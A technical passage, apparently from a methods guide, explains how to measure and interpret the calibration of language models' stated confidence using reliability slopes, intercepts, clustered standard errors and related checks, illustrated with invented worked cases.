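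When its answers are grouped by problem length, this model is overconfident by 7.5 points on long problems and underconfident by 7.5 points on short ones. It shows the hard-easy effect (overconfidence on hard questions and less of it, or underconfidence, on easy ones) even though it is perfectly calibrated. So a response slope below 1 doesn't show that the confidence is badly scaled.

Forcing β up to 1 would make calibration worse. The model would have to state 100% confidence on problems it classifies as short and 60% on the others. Its mean confidence would then match its success rate on both kinds of problem, but its 100% answers would be right only 85% of the time and its 60% answers 75% of the time, and b would fall to 0.25.

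### The gap between right and wrong answers

A related slope needs only one marked answer per question. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, regressed forecasts on outcomes coded 0 or 1. The slope of that regression is a difference between two averages:

gap = mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong.

If A is the model's accuracy, the covariance between confidence and correctness is gap × A(1 − A), so the gap and the reliability slope are linked:

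b = gap × A(1 − A) / Var(c).

The model that gave 60% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one has a gap of 0.10 and a reliability slope of 10.

The ideal gap is 1, which requires 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one. A calibrated model can have a much smaller gap. The model in the earlier example gave 90% confidence on fifty questions (45 right) and 70% on fifty others (35 right). It is calibrated, but its mean confidence is 81.25% when right and 75% when wrong, a gap of 0.06. People also fall far short of 1. Yates asked 38 volunteers from two Michigan universities to forecast 20 college basketball games, and their average gap was 0.074. The volunteer with the best Brier score had a gap of 0.28.

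The gap is therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions. Most of its distance from 1 may be uncertainty that rescaling the confidence could not remove, so that distance is not a reliable measure of calibration error.

### Fitting the line

In Case A, an invented model answers 1,000 different questions once each. It states 80% confidence on 200 answers and gets 40% of them right, 90% on 300 answers and gets 65% right, and 100% on 500 answers and gets 90% right. Accuracy rises 25 points for every 10-point rise in confidence, so b = 2.5 and a = 0.40 − 2.5 × 0.80 = −1.6.

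Real data seldom lie exactly on a line. The least-squares estimates are

b = Σ (cᵢ − c̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (cᵢ − c̄)² and a = ȳ − b c̄,

where c̄ is mean confidence and ȳ is accuracy. The evaluator should fit the line to individual answers and not to the dots of a reliability diagram, which would give every bin equal weight whatever its size.

A straight line is an odd model for outcomes that are either 0 or 1. Case A's line reaches an accuracy of zero at a confidence of 0.64 and is negative below that. Battey, Cox and Jackson, in *On the linear in probability model for binary data*, list as one advantage of a linear model that its coefficients can have a more direct empirical interpretation. Here, the slope means 25 points of accuracy for every 10 points of confidence. The negative accuracies don't matter as long as nobody uses the line outside the range of confidence that the model stated. The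 intercept of −1.6 has no meaning of its own, because it is the line's value at a confidence of zero, which this model never states.

### Errors clustered by question

Ten answers to the same question aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because a model that misreads the cookie problem once will probably misread it again. The guide to CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistical language R, gives the same warning about patients from the same hospital.

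Clustered standard errors deal with this by adding up the errors within each question before squaring them. With eᵢ = yᵢ − a − b cᵢ for the distance of answer i from the line:

SE(b) = √( Σ over questions [ Σ over its answers (cᵢ − c̄) eᵢ ]² ) / Σ (cᵢ − c̄)².

When each question has one answer, the formula reduces to the usual standard-error formula for data with unequal scatter. For case A, it gives a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% confidence interval for the slope from 2.16 to 2.84.

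Suppose the 1,000 answers came from 100 questions, and the ten answers to each question all had the same confidence and mark. The slope would still be 2.5, but the clustered standard error would be √10 times as large, 0.54, with an interval from 1.44 to 3.56. An evaluator who ignored the clustering would report the earlier, narrower interval. Real samples fall between the extremes of independent answers and identical ones.

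The evaluator can instead use the bootstrap, which needs no formula. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each one, refits the line, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the slopes is the interval. *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2019) used 2,000 bootstrap rounds for similar measures in medicine.

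### Testing the slope and intercept together

The next step is to test whether a = 0 and b = 1 at the same time. A slope of 1 proves little by itself. Stevens and Poppe took an equation that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure at the clinic and at home, and added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. This made the predictions useless, but the slope stayed at 1.015. In twelve rounds of validation of a model for deep-vein thrombosis, they also found that the slope correlated strongly with AUROC (0.95) but hardly at all with whether the predicted risks were too high overall (0.016).

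A joint test that allows for clustering uses the Wald statistic. If d is the pair (a, b − 1) and V is the clustered covariance matrix of the two estimates:

W = dᵀ V⁻¹ d.

If confidence is calibrated and the sample is large, W exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time. In case A, the slope is almost nine standard errors above 1, which alone makes W at least 76. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues describe a likelihood-ratio test of the same hypothesis for the logistic version of the regression. The standard likelihood-ratio test assumes independent observations, so the Wald test is safer when there are several answers per question.

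The joint test detects large faults much more reliably than small ones. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) ran it on simulated patients whose true risks were known. The test rejected calibration in about 40% of cases when the predictions were off by 1 percentage point on average, and in about 98% when they were off by 5.

### Choosing a margin

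Very large samples have the opposite problem. As Lane points out, a test with a big enough sample will always reject an exact hypothesis, because real data never match a theoretical distribution perfectly. With 100,000 answers, a slope of 1.03 could fail the joint test, though no user would notice the difference from a slope of 1.

The last step is to check whether b is close enough to 1, within a margin that the evaluator chose before looking at the data. In his simulations, Ebrahim required the slope to be within 0.1 of 1 and set similar limits on the intercept and the mean. The same margin seems reasonable for a language model's linear slope. If confidence ranges from 50% to 100% and matches average accuracy at the middle of that range, a slope of 1.1 means that fitted accuracy spans 55 points instead of 50, an error of 2.5 points at each end.

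The 95% interval for b can then give three results. If all of it lies within the margin, the slope is close enough to 1. If all of it lies outside, as in case A, the slope is wrong by an amount that matters. If it straddles the edge of the margin, the result is inconclusive. Small studies will often be inconclusive, and it would be a mistake to report that they found a slope of 1 just because the joint test did not reject it.

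The slope estimate is much more precise when the confidences vary widely. Case A's confidences are all between 80% and 100%, so narrowing its interval to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take about 11,300 independent answers. A model that also uses the lower half of the scale needs far fewer, as in case B below.

Estimating the response slope takes the same steps, with one row per question and the success rate as the predictor. The slope's ideal value is less clear, since a calibrated model will usually have β below 1. Random error in the success rates also pulls β towards zero, a problem covered in the next section.

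### The logistic version

Cox's original regression works on log-odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(c / (1 − c)),

where P is the fitted probability that the answer is correct. Calibrated confidence again has a = 0 and b = 1, and P always stays between 0 and 1. To measure overall over- or underconfidence, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues fix b at 1 and estimate a alone. A positive a then means underconfidence and a negative a means overconfidence.

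When the slope is 1, a positive intercept means that confidence is too low. For example, with a = 1 and b = 1, a confidence of 0.5 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.73. calzone's *COX calibration analysis*, a guide to a Python package, incorrectly describes a positive intercept as overconfidence. The package's calculations seem sound, though. On 1,000 simulated sets of calibrated predictions, its slope test gave false rejections for 3.9% and its intercept test for 5.6%, close to the intended 5%.

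Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give a medical example of both faults at once. When researchers tested a model for coronary artery disease on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme.

The logistic version has a serious drawback for language models because they can report a confidence of 1, which has infinite log-odds. Austin and Steyerberg had the same problem when one of their models predicted a risk of exactly zero for some patients, so they used plain probabilities instead. The alternative is clipping, which replaces 1 with a slightly lower number before fitting. In case A, half the answers have a confidence of 1, so the slope depends almost entirely on the number chosen.

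| Confidence of 1 replaced by | Logistic slope in case A |
|---|---|
| 0.975 | 1.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 0.999 | 0.42 |

The same 1,000 answers show confidence that varies too little with one clipping value and far too much with another, because log-odds stretch the top of the scale. In log-odds, the step from 0.8 to 0.9 is 0.81, the step from 0.9 to 0.99 is 2.40, and the step from 0.9 to 0.999 is 4.71. A model's "100%" probably doesn't correspond specifically to either 0.99 or 0.999.

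For stated confidence, the linear slope is the better default. An evaluator who prefers the logistic slope should fix the clipping value in advance and report the slope for at least one other value. Dropping the answers at 100% avoids having to choose a clipping value, and in case A it gives a slope of 1.26, but it discards half the data, including the answers users are most likely to trust. The logistic slope is better suited to confidence that rarely equals exactly 0 or 1, such as many token probabilities.

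The linear and logistic slopes also shouldn't share a column in a results table. Both are 1 when confidence is calibrated, but they can differ widely when it isn't. For only case A's answers at 80% and 90% confidence, the linear slope is 2.5 and the logistic slope is 1.26.

### Three worked cases

The table sets case A beside two other invented models. Case B spreads its confidence widely, and case C never changes it.

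| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Answers at each level | 200, 300, 500 | equal numbers | all |
| Accuracy at each level | 0.40, 0.65, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Overconfidence | 0.205 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.205 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.217 | 0.196 | 0.048 |
| Reliability slope b | 2.5 | 0.4 | undefined |
| Intercept a | −1.6 | 0.45 | undefined |
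| Yates's gap | 0.076 | 0.089 | 0 |

Case A is overconfident at every level, so its ECE equals its overconfidence. You can't tell from either number that the error is 40 points on the 80% answers and only 10 points on the 100% answers. Subtracting 20.5 points from every confidence would correct the average but leave the slope at 2.5. The model's "80%" would become 59.5%, which is still much too high, and its "100%" would become 79.5%, which is too low.

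If the model had instead stated 40%, 65% and 90%, it would have been calibrated, with a slope of 1. Yates's gap would have risen only to 0.19. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, splits the Brier score in a way that helps to explain this. With σ for a standard deviation:

Brier = (σ_c − σ_y)² + 2(σ_c σ_y − Cov(c, y)) + (c̄ − ȳ)².

The three terms measure the mismatch in spread between confidence and outcomes, the shortfall from a perfect correlation, and the overall bias. All three are zero for a perfect forecast. For case A they are 0.136, 0.039 and 0.042. For the calibrated version they are 0.063, 0.098 and 0, so the total falls from 0.217 to 0.161, but nearly half of the spread term remains. Removing the rest by making confidence vary as much as the outcomes would make the model badly overconfident at the top of the scale. Confidence should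 vary that much only if it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

Case B has no overconfidence on average, since its mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%. But its accuracy is 65% at 50% confidence and 85% at 100% confidence, a rise of only 20 points for a 50-point rise in confidence, so the slope is 0.4. With 300 answers at each level, the standard error of the slope is 0.07 and the 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 0.53. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 1,600 answers, a seventh of the number required in case A.

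Case B's confidence also does worse than no information at all, at least by the Brier score. If the model had stated 75% every time, it would have scored 0.1875 instead of 0.196. When mean confidence equals accuracy, Yates's decomposition of the score reduces to

Brier = A(1 − A) + Var(c) × (1 − 2b).

A constant confidence equal to the accuracy A scores A(1 − A), and any model with a reliability slope below 0.5 does worse than that. People often do worse than a constant too; only nine of the 38 basketball forecasters beat a constant forecast equal to the share of games the home team won. Case B scores badly because of the scale of its confidence, but that confidence still contains useful information, because its higher-confidence answers are more likely to be right.

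Case C, the always-95% model, has the best Brier score of the three, mostly because it gets nearly everything right. Its reliability slope is undefined because the numerator and denominator are both zero. If some questions are harder for the model than others, its response slope is 0, the clearest possible sign of under-sensitivity.

Nearly constant confidence is more dangerous than constant confidence because software still returns a slope. Suppose 999 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and 95% of them are right, and one stray answer has a confidence of 0.90. The slope is 19 if the stray answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. An evaluator should always report the standard deviation of the confidence next to the slope.

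### Reading the slope and intercept

The sign of the intercept is easy to misread. Case B has an intercept of 0.45 and no underconfidence on average, because the intercept describes the line at a confidence of zero. Overconfidence depends on both numbers:

mean confidence − accuracy = (1 − b) × c̄ − a.

A more helpful number is the confidence at which the fitted line crosses the diagonal, where confidence and accuracy are equal. Setting a + b c = c gives

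crossing point = a / (1 − b).

If b is above 1, the model is overconfident below the crossing point and underconfident above it. If b is below 1, the reverse is true. Case B's line crosses at 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, in the middle of its range. Case A's line crosses at −1.6/−1.5 = 1.07, which is above the maximum possible confidence of 1, so case A is overconfident everywhere.

A reliability slope between 0 and 1 can mean that confidence overreacts to difficulty or that it varies at random. The response slope helps to separate the two, since a value above 1 points to overreaction and a value below 1 to noise. Even a = 0 with b = 1 shows only what Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues call weak calibration, because the fitted line can lie on the diagonal while the model is overconfident at both ends of its range and underconfident in the middle. They suggest at least 200 events and 200 non-events before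 drawing a flexible curve to look for this kind of pattern. A model that is right 95% of the time would need to answer about 4,000 questions to produce 200 wrong answers.

In the table, "range" means the range of confidence that the model actually uses, and "under-sensitive" and "over-sensitive" refer to the reliability slope.

| Slope b | Intercept a | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No fault that a straight line can detect | 90% and 70% confidence, with the same accuracies |
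| 1 | Below 0 | Overconfident by the same amount at every level | Every confidence 20 points too high: a = −0.2 |
| 1 | Above 0 | Underconfident by the same amount at every level | Every confidence 20 points too low: a = 0.2 |
| Above 1 | a/(1 − b) inside the range | Under-sensitive: overconfident at the low end, underconfident at the high end | Confidence 75% and 85%, accuracy 70% and 90%: b = 2, a = −0.8 |
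| Above 1 | a/(1 − b) above the range | Under-sensitive and overconfident throughout | Case A |
| Above 1 | a/(1 − b) below the range | Under-sensitive and underconfident throughout | Confidence 60% and 70%, accuracy 70% and 90%: b = 2, a = −0.5 |
| Between 0 and 1 | a/(1 − b) inside the range | Over-sensitive: underconfident at the low end, overconfident at the high end | Case B |
| Between 0 and 1 | a/(1 − b) below the range | Over-sensitive and overconfident throughout | Confidence 80% and 100%, accuracy 70% and 80%: b = 0.5, a = 0.3 |
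| Between 0 and 1 | a/(1 − b) above the range | Over-sensitive and underconfident throughout | Confidence 50% and 70%, accuracy 75% and 85%: b = 0.5, a = 0.5 |
| 0 | Equal to the accuracy | Accuracy shows no upward or downward trend with confidence | Confidence 60% and 90%, accuracy 75% at both: a = 0.75 |
| Below 0 | Above the accuracy | Higher confidence goes with lower accuracy | Confidence 80% and 90%, accuracy 70% and 60%: b = −1, a = 1.5 |
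| Undefined | Undefined | Confidence never changes, so only the response slope can show under-sensitivity | Case C |

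## When the slope misleads and what to check beside it

A reliability slope of 0.8 can come from a model that exaggerates the differences between easy and hard questions, or from one whose confidence contains random error. It can also come from pooling two tasks, even when confidence carries no information about correctness within either. A few additional, easily computed statistics distinguish these cases.

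### Random error in the confidence

Suppose a model's judgement of its own chances is exactly right and has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, but each number it states is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error adds to the variance of confidence and leaves its covariance with success unchanged, so

b = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.0100 / 0.0125 = 0.8.

The slope correctly describes the model's stated confidence. Random error pushes some of the highest confidence levels above the model's underlying judgement, so a user should expect accuracy to fall a little short of them. Mistaking this shortfall for exaggeration would lead the user to rescale the numbers, when averaging several of them for the same question is the way to reduce random error.

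An evaluator can tell the two apart by asking for a confidence in the same answer several times. If s² is the average variance among the repeats for one answer, the corrected slope is

b × Var(c) / (Var(c) − s²).

In the example, s² is 0.0025, and the corrected slope is 0.8 × 0.0125 / 0.0100 = 1. Averaging five replies per answer has a similar effect, reducing the error variance to 0.0005 and raising the slope to 0.95. If the slope stays at 0.8 no matter how many replies are averaged, the model's confidence really is exaggerated. At a temperature of zero, the repeated replies will be nearly identical, but the wording of the prompt also introduces error, so it makes sense to repeat the question in several wordings.

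Random error of this kind pulls the slope towards zero, so it can't explain a slope above 1. If case A's confidence contained random error, its slope would have been higher than 2.5 without it.

### Random error in the success rate

The response slope has the success rate on the right-hand side, so error in the success rate weakens it in the same way. Suppose a model's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and its confidence equals the success probability on every question, for a true slope of 1. The success probabilities have a variance of 1/12. The average of μ(1 − μ) is 1/6, so estimating each one from ten samples adds an error variance of 1/60. The measured slope is

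β = (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/60) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

The fitted line gives a confidence of 8% for questions with no correct samples out of ten and 92% for questions with ten. A flawless model's confidence is correct, but it looks overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones because the measured success rates are too extreme. Questions with no correct samples have an average success probability of 1/12, or 8%, because the model failed some of them all ten times by chance.

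For this even spread, k samples shrink the slope by a factor of k/(k + 2), which is 0.91 for 20 samples and 0.98 for 100. For any other spread, the evaluator can estimate the factor from the data. With p̂ for a question's observed success rate:

λ = 1 − mean of [p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1)] / Var(p̂), and corrected β = measured β / λ.

The estimated slope shrinks much more when success probabilities are close together. If half the questions have a success probability of 0.9 and half 0.7, the variance of these probabilities is only 0.01, while estimating each from ten samples adds an error variance of 0.015. A true slope of 1 then comes out as 0.4, and as only 0.87 even with 100 samples. Dividing the slope by a λ as low as 0.4 to correct it also magnifies its random error, so taking more samples is better than making a large correction.

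Another solution is to compare groups of questions that differ in a known way, such as the number of steps. A group's average success rate over hundreds of questions is fairly precise even with one sample per question. The questions can't be grouped by their observed success rates, because that would keep the error. LifeEval avoids the problem because the actual probability is known.

### Overconfident and underconfident on the same answers

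Psychologists long disagreed about this kind of error in human judgement. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions looked at stated probability as a function of objective probability and found people too cautious. Researchers studying calibration looked at the share of correct answers as a function of stated probability and found people overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They then reproduced both with a model in which people report a true judgement plus random error.

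A hypothetical language model answers 1,200 questions, of which 400 have a success probability of 60%, 400 of 80% and 400 of 100%. It judges each probability perfectly, but half the time an error shifts the number it states one step up or down, with equal probability. It states only 60%, 80% or 100%, so an error that would go past either end of this scale leaves the number unchanged.

| Success probability | States 60% | States 80% | States 100% | Mean confidence |
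|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 100 | 0 | 65% |
| 80% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 80% |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 300 | 95% |
| Share correct | 65% | 80% | 95% | |

The bottom row and the last column both have a slope of 0.75, but they show opposite errors at the top of the scale. The bottom row shows overconfidence, since answers with 100% confidence are right only 95% of the time. The last column shows underconfidence, since the model's confidence averages only 95% on questions it always solves. The last column also shows a hard-easy effect, with 5 points of overconfidence on the hardest questions and 5 points of underconfidence on the easiest.

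Errors at the ends of the confidence scale can go in only one direction, so they pull average confidence towards the middle. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) call this a scale-end effect in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*.

They also describe a second artefact, which can occur even when confidence has no error. For example, four sets of questions might each have a mean confidence and long-run accuracy of 75%, but observed accuracies that happen to be 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. Overconfidence is then −5, 5, −5 and 5 points, so it correlates perfectly with measured difficulty although the sets are equally difficult. This happens because observed accuracy is used to calculate both overconfidence and difficulty. An evaluator who plots overconfidence against accuracy across benchmarks can avoid this by splitting each benchmark in half and measuring difficulty on one half and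 overconfidence on the other.

Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies with two-option general-knowledge questions and found that the hard-easy effect almost disappeared when they controlled for these two artefacts. They allow for a more genuine version of the effect, in which confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, so sets with low accuracy have relatively high confidence every time the study is repeated. They doubt that a bias in thinking explains this version either.

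Harvey (1997) objected that those who explain overconfidence by random error appear to mean something different by the word than the psychologists who set out to explain it. The objection partly applies to language models too. In the table, mean confidence and accuracy are both 80% overall, so the random error produces no net overconfidence. It therefore can't explain why a model averages 98% confidence but gets 82% right, especially since errors near the top of the scale mostly lower confidence. Random error can explain a slope below 1 or a hard-easy effect. Language models are also easier to test repeatedly than people, who may remember what they said the first time.

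### Benchmarks that are too easy

A benchmark on which a model makes few mistakes says little about the slope. For roughly calibrated confidence, the standard error of the reliability slope is about

SE(b) ≈ √(A(1 − A)) / (σ_c √N),

where A is accuracy, σ_c is the standard deviation of confidence and N is the number of questions. The table applies this to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K at 95% accuracy. A standard deviation of 0.05 is realistic, since DeepSeek V4's was 0.052 when it guessed authors' ages.

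| Standard deviation of confidence | Standard error | 95% interval around a slope of 1 | Questions needed for ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.76 to 1.24 | about 7,300 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.41 to 1.59 | about 45,600 |

Even the full GSM8K dataset is therefore too small to show whether such a model's slope is within 0.1 of 1. Sampling several answers per question helps only a little, because answers to the same question are not independent.

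Even small models now score this close to 100%, as gpt-oss-20b did with 96% on GSM8K. Scores are now nearly as high on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their first-attempt accuracies were between 94.8% and 96.4%, which leaves 18 to 26 wrong answers per model.

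With so few mistakes, the errors in GSM8K's answer key can distort the results. Suppose they affect 2% of the problems, the upper limit of its creators' estimate, and a model with 96% measured accuracy gets all of those marked wrong. About 26 of its 53 marked mistakes would then be the key's fault. If the faulty problems are spread evenly across confidence levels, the damage differs between the measures:

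- The slope shrinks by only 2%.
- Measured overconfidence rises by about 2 points.
- AUROC suffers badly. A model whose confidence separates its real mistakes perfectly would score 0.75 instead of 1, because half of the "wrong" answers are really right and have the confidence to match.

The evaluator can read all 53 answers, and should also look for replies that the marking software failed to parse. Before Althoubi removed such replies, one model appeared to give 20 distinct answers on a benchmark with four options.

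Harder questions solve the precision problem, but how the evaluator selects them matters. Suppose a model is calibrated at 80% on a set of questions, and the evaluator keeps only the ones it failed. On a second attempt, its confidence will still be around 80% but its accuracy will be lower, so it will look overconfident. Juslin and colleagues describe a similar argument that people's overconfidence could be a side effect of unrepresentative questions. Their review found a difference between representative and selected questions that difficulty alone did not explain. Choosing hard questions by a feature such as the number of steps is safer than choosing them by the tested model's failures.

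### Curves that a straight line misses

A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 do not guarantee calibration. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers at three confidence levels:

| Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 90% | −10 points |
| 100% | 95% | 5 points |

Accuracy and confidence both rise by 40 points from the lowest confidence level to the highest, so the slope is 1. Mean confidence and mean accuracy are both 80%, so the intercept is 0. The joint test of slope and intercept would have no deviation to detect, however many answers the evaluator collected. But the model is overconfident at both ends and underconfident in the middle, and its ECE is 0.067.

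The simplest check is to add a squared term to the regression:

correctness = θ₀ + θ₁c + θ₂c².

Calibrated confidence has coefficients of 0, 1 and 0, while the example has −2.3, 7 and −3.75. Lane describes a Wald test that compares the three fitted coefficients with the ideal ones. With 100 answers at each level, the example's quadratic coefficient is 3.7 standard errors from zero, so even a fairly small study would be enough to detect the curve. Lane warns that a parabola may fit badly if the true curve is more complicated.

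Stated confidence often takes so few values that the evaluator can list the accuracy at each one. Token probabilities take many values, and grouping them requires an arbitrary choice of bins. Lane describes a plot that needs no bins. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and plots a running total of correctness minus confidence. The total stays near zero if the confidence is calibrated. For 300 answers from the model in the example, it falls to −5 over the 60% answers, climbs to 5 over the 80% answers, and returns to 0 over the 100% answers. Because these errors cancel, the evaluator would miss the miscalibration by looking only at the final total.

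### Pooled tasks and models

Errors can also cancel between groups of questions that share the same confidence. A slope fitted to several tasks or models at once mixes two relationships. One is how accuracy changes with confidence within each group, and the other is how average accuracy changes with average confidence between groups. If the slope within every group is the same, the pooled slope is

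b = w × b_between + (1 − w) × b_within,

where w is the share of the variance of confidence that lies between groups.

Suppose a model's average confidence equals its accuracy on two tasks with equally many questions, at 95% on arithmetic and 75% on logic puzzles. Within each task, its confidence varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, but this variation is unrelated to whether its answers are correct. The slope is then 1 between tasks and 0 within them. The between-task share of the variance in confidence, w, is 0.01/0.0125 = 0.8, so the pooled slope is also 0.8. The pooled slope is high even though a user can't use the model's confidence to decide which arithmetic answers to check.

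Pooling models can even reverse the sign. In the next table, each model has equal numbers of answers at its two levels.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% and 70% | 80% and 90% | 1 |
| Bold | 90% and 100% | 50% and 60% | 1 |
| Both together | 60% to 100% | 50% to 90% | −0.8 |

Pooling models can produce a misleading slope in real data. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models guessed authors' ages, and their stated confidence predicted which model had produced an answer far more reliably than whether the answer was correct. The models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 points. The published figures imply that about 60% of the variance in confidence lay between models and that the pooled slope was about −1.1, whereas Claude Fable 5 alone had a slope of about +0.6. The study used only three texts, so these values won't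 carry over to other tasks, but the risk applies to any table that pools models.

The remedy is to fit a separate slope for each model and task. If there are too few answers for that, the evaluator can give each group its own intercept and estimate one shared slope, so that differences between group averages don't affect the slope.

Difficulty can create the same problem within a single benchmark. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether their method, which estimates confidence partly from a model's record on similar tasks, did more than recognise hard questions. They scored each question's difficulty by how well three other models did on it, and computed AUROC using only pairs of attempts at questions with the same score. Their method still reached 0.79, which was 0.05 above stated confidence. A score from three models is coarse, so some differences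 in difficulty probably remained among questions with the same score.

A drop towards 0.5 in this check, like the one in Bailo's Doom study, isn't always a fault. Confidence that follows difficulty works if the aim is to predict success rates. The drop matters to a user who wants to know whether a particular answer is right.

### Lucky guesses

On multiple-choice questions, a model can be right by luck, and no confidence signal can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi works out how much this limits AUROC. Let g be the chance of guessing correctly, such as 0.25 with four options. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is

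A = K + (1 − K)g, so K = (A − g) / (1 − g).

A share K/A of its correct answers come from knowledge, and the best possible signal ranks all of these above every wrong answer. The remaining share, (1 − K)g/A, are lucky guesses, and against a wrong answer these do no better than a coin flip. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

K/A + ½(1 − K)g/A.

Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, had an AUROC of 0.605 for sampled confidence on GPQA's four-option science questions. Its accuracy was 38.6%, which gives K = 0.18. More than half of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and the highest AUROC it could reach would be 0.735. The signal was still mediocre, but its AUROC was nearly half of the way from chance to that ceiling, compared with about a fifth of the way to a perfect score of 1.

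The next table gives the maximum AUROC for the kinds of question used in reasoning tests. At 60% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.65 would be close to the maximum on yes-or-no questions but poor on five-option questions.

| Accuracy | Two options (StrategyQA) | Four options (GPQA) | Five options (CommonsenseQA, LSAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

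All sixteen of Althoubi's combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark stayed below their ceilings, by at least 0.094. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two options, would only lower the ceiling further. This holds as long as the model never does worse than chance. But misconceptions lead models to choose the same wrong option nearly every time on some questions. A signal that identified those questions could exceed the ceiling, so the ceiling is better used as a reference point than as a strict limit.

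Lucky guesses don't change the ideal slope. A model that states 100% when it solves the problem and 25% when it guesses among four options is calibrated and has a slope of 1. But a model might state 0% when it guesses, perhaps because it reports whether it solved the problem instead of the probability that its answer is correct. Its guesses are still right 25% of the time, so the slope is 0.75 and the intercept is 0.25. With two options, both would be 0.5. If the slope is near 1 − g and the intercept is near g, where g is the chance of guessing correctly, the evaluator should change the prompt to ask for the probability that the chosen option is correct before concluding that the model's confidence is over-sensitive.

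### The sign of the intercept

Published guides disagree about what a positive intercept means. Lane's review and the calzone guide both say that in Cox's regression it indicates overconfidence. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues, 2026) says instead that it means the predictions are too low.

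Garcia and colleagues are right, as one line of algebra shows. With the slope fixed at 1, Cox's regression becomes

a = ln(P / (1 − P)) − ln(c / (1 − c)),

where P is the fitted accuracy at confidence c. The intercept is positive exactly when P is greater than c, which is underconfidence. The linear version is even simpler, since a is then accuracy minus mean confidence.

The confusion may come from the response slope, where the axes are swapped. When that slope is 1, the intercept equals mean confidence minus success rate, so a positive intercept does mean overconfidence. A report should state which variable is on each axis.

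When the slope isn't 1, the sign of the logistic intercept can be misleading. The intercept describes the fit at a confidence of 50%, where the log-odds are zero, and many models never state a confidence that low. If the intercept and slope are both 0.5, the positive intercept suggests underconfidence, but fitted accuracy exceeds confidence only when confidence is below 73%. At 95% confidence, fitted accuracy is only 88%. Mean confidence minus accuracy is a safer guide to overall overconfidence.

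The labels for the slope can be just as confusing. Garcia and colleagues follow a common usage in which "overconfident" (a slope below 1) and "underconfident" (a slope above 1) describe how extreme the predictions are. Under that usage, case A, with a slope of 2.5, would count as underconfident, although its confidence exceeds its accuracy at every level.

Software packages use different conventions, so it helps to test a package on made-up data first. If every confidence in that data is 20 points too high, the intercept of the reliability regression should be negative.

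### What to report beside the slope

Stevens and Poppe recommend never using the slope alone to measure calibration. The table lists what a reader needs alongside a slope and gives the values for case B, the model with widely spread confidence and a slope of 0.4.

| Report | What it can reveal | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept, and mean confidence minus accuracy | Confidence that is too high or too low overall | 0.45, and 0 |
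| Accuracy at each confidence level, or a fitted curve | Errors that cancel along a straight line | 65%, 75%, 85%: no bend |
| AUROC, with the chance ceiling for multiple-choice questions | Confidence that ranks answers poorly | 0.62 |
| Standard deviation of confidence, and the number of wrong answers | A slope that rests on too little variation or too few mistakes | 0.20, and 225 of 900 |
| Variance between repeated confidences or success rates | A slope below 1 that comes from random error | Needs repeated samples |
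| Slope and AUROC within each model, task and level of difficulty | A relationship that exists only between groups | Needs a difficulty label for each question |

A single pass through a benchmark can't fill in the last two rows, which would determine the next step for case B. The model needs more samples if the slope rises from 0.4 towards 1 when the evaluator averages repeated confidences, and a different scale if the slope stays at 0.4 within every level of difficulty.

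## Slopes measured as questions get harder

Few researchers have fitted a slope to language models' confidence, and the variables on the two axes differ from study to study. The clearest evidence comes from LifeEval, the lifespan-guessing test, because a life table gives the true chance of success on every question.

### A test with known probabilities

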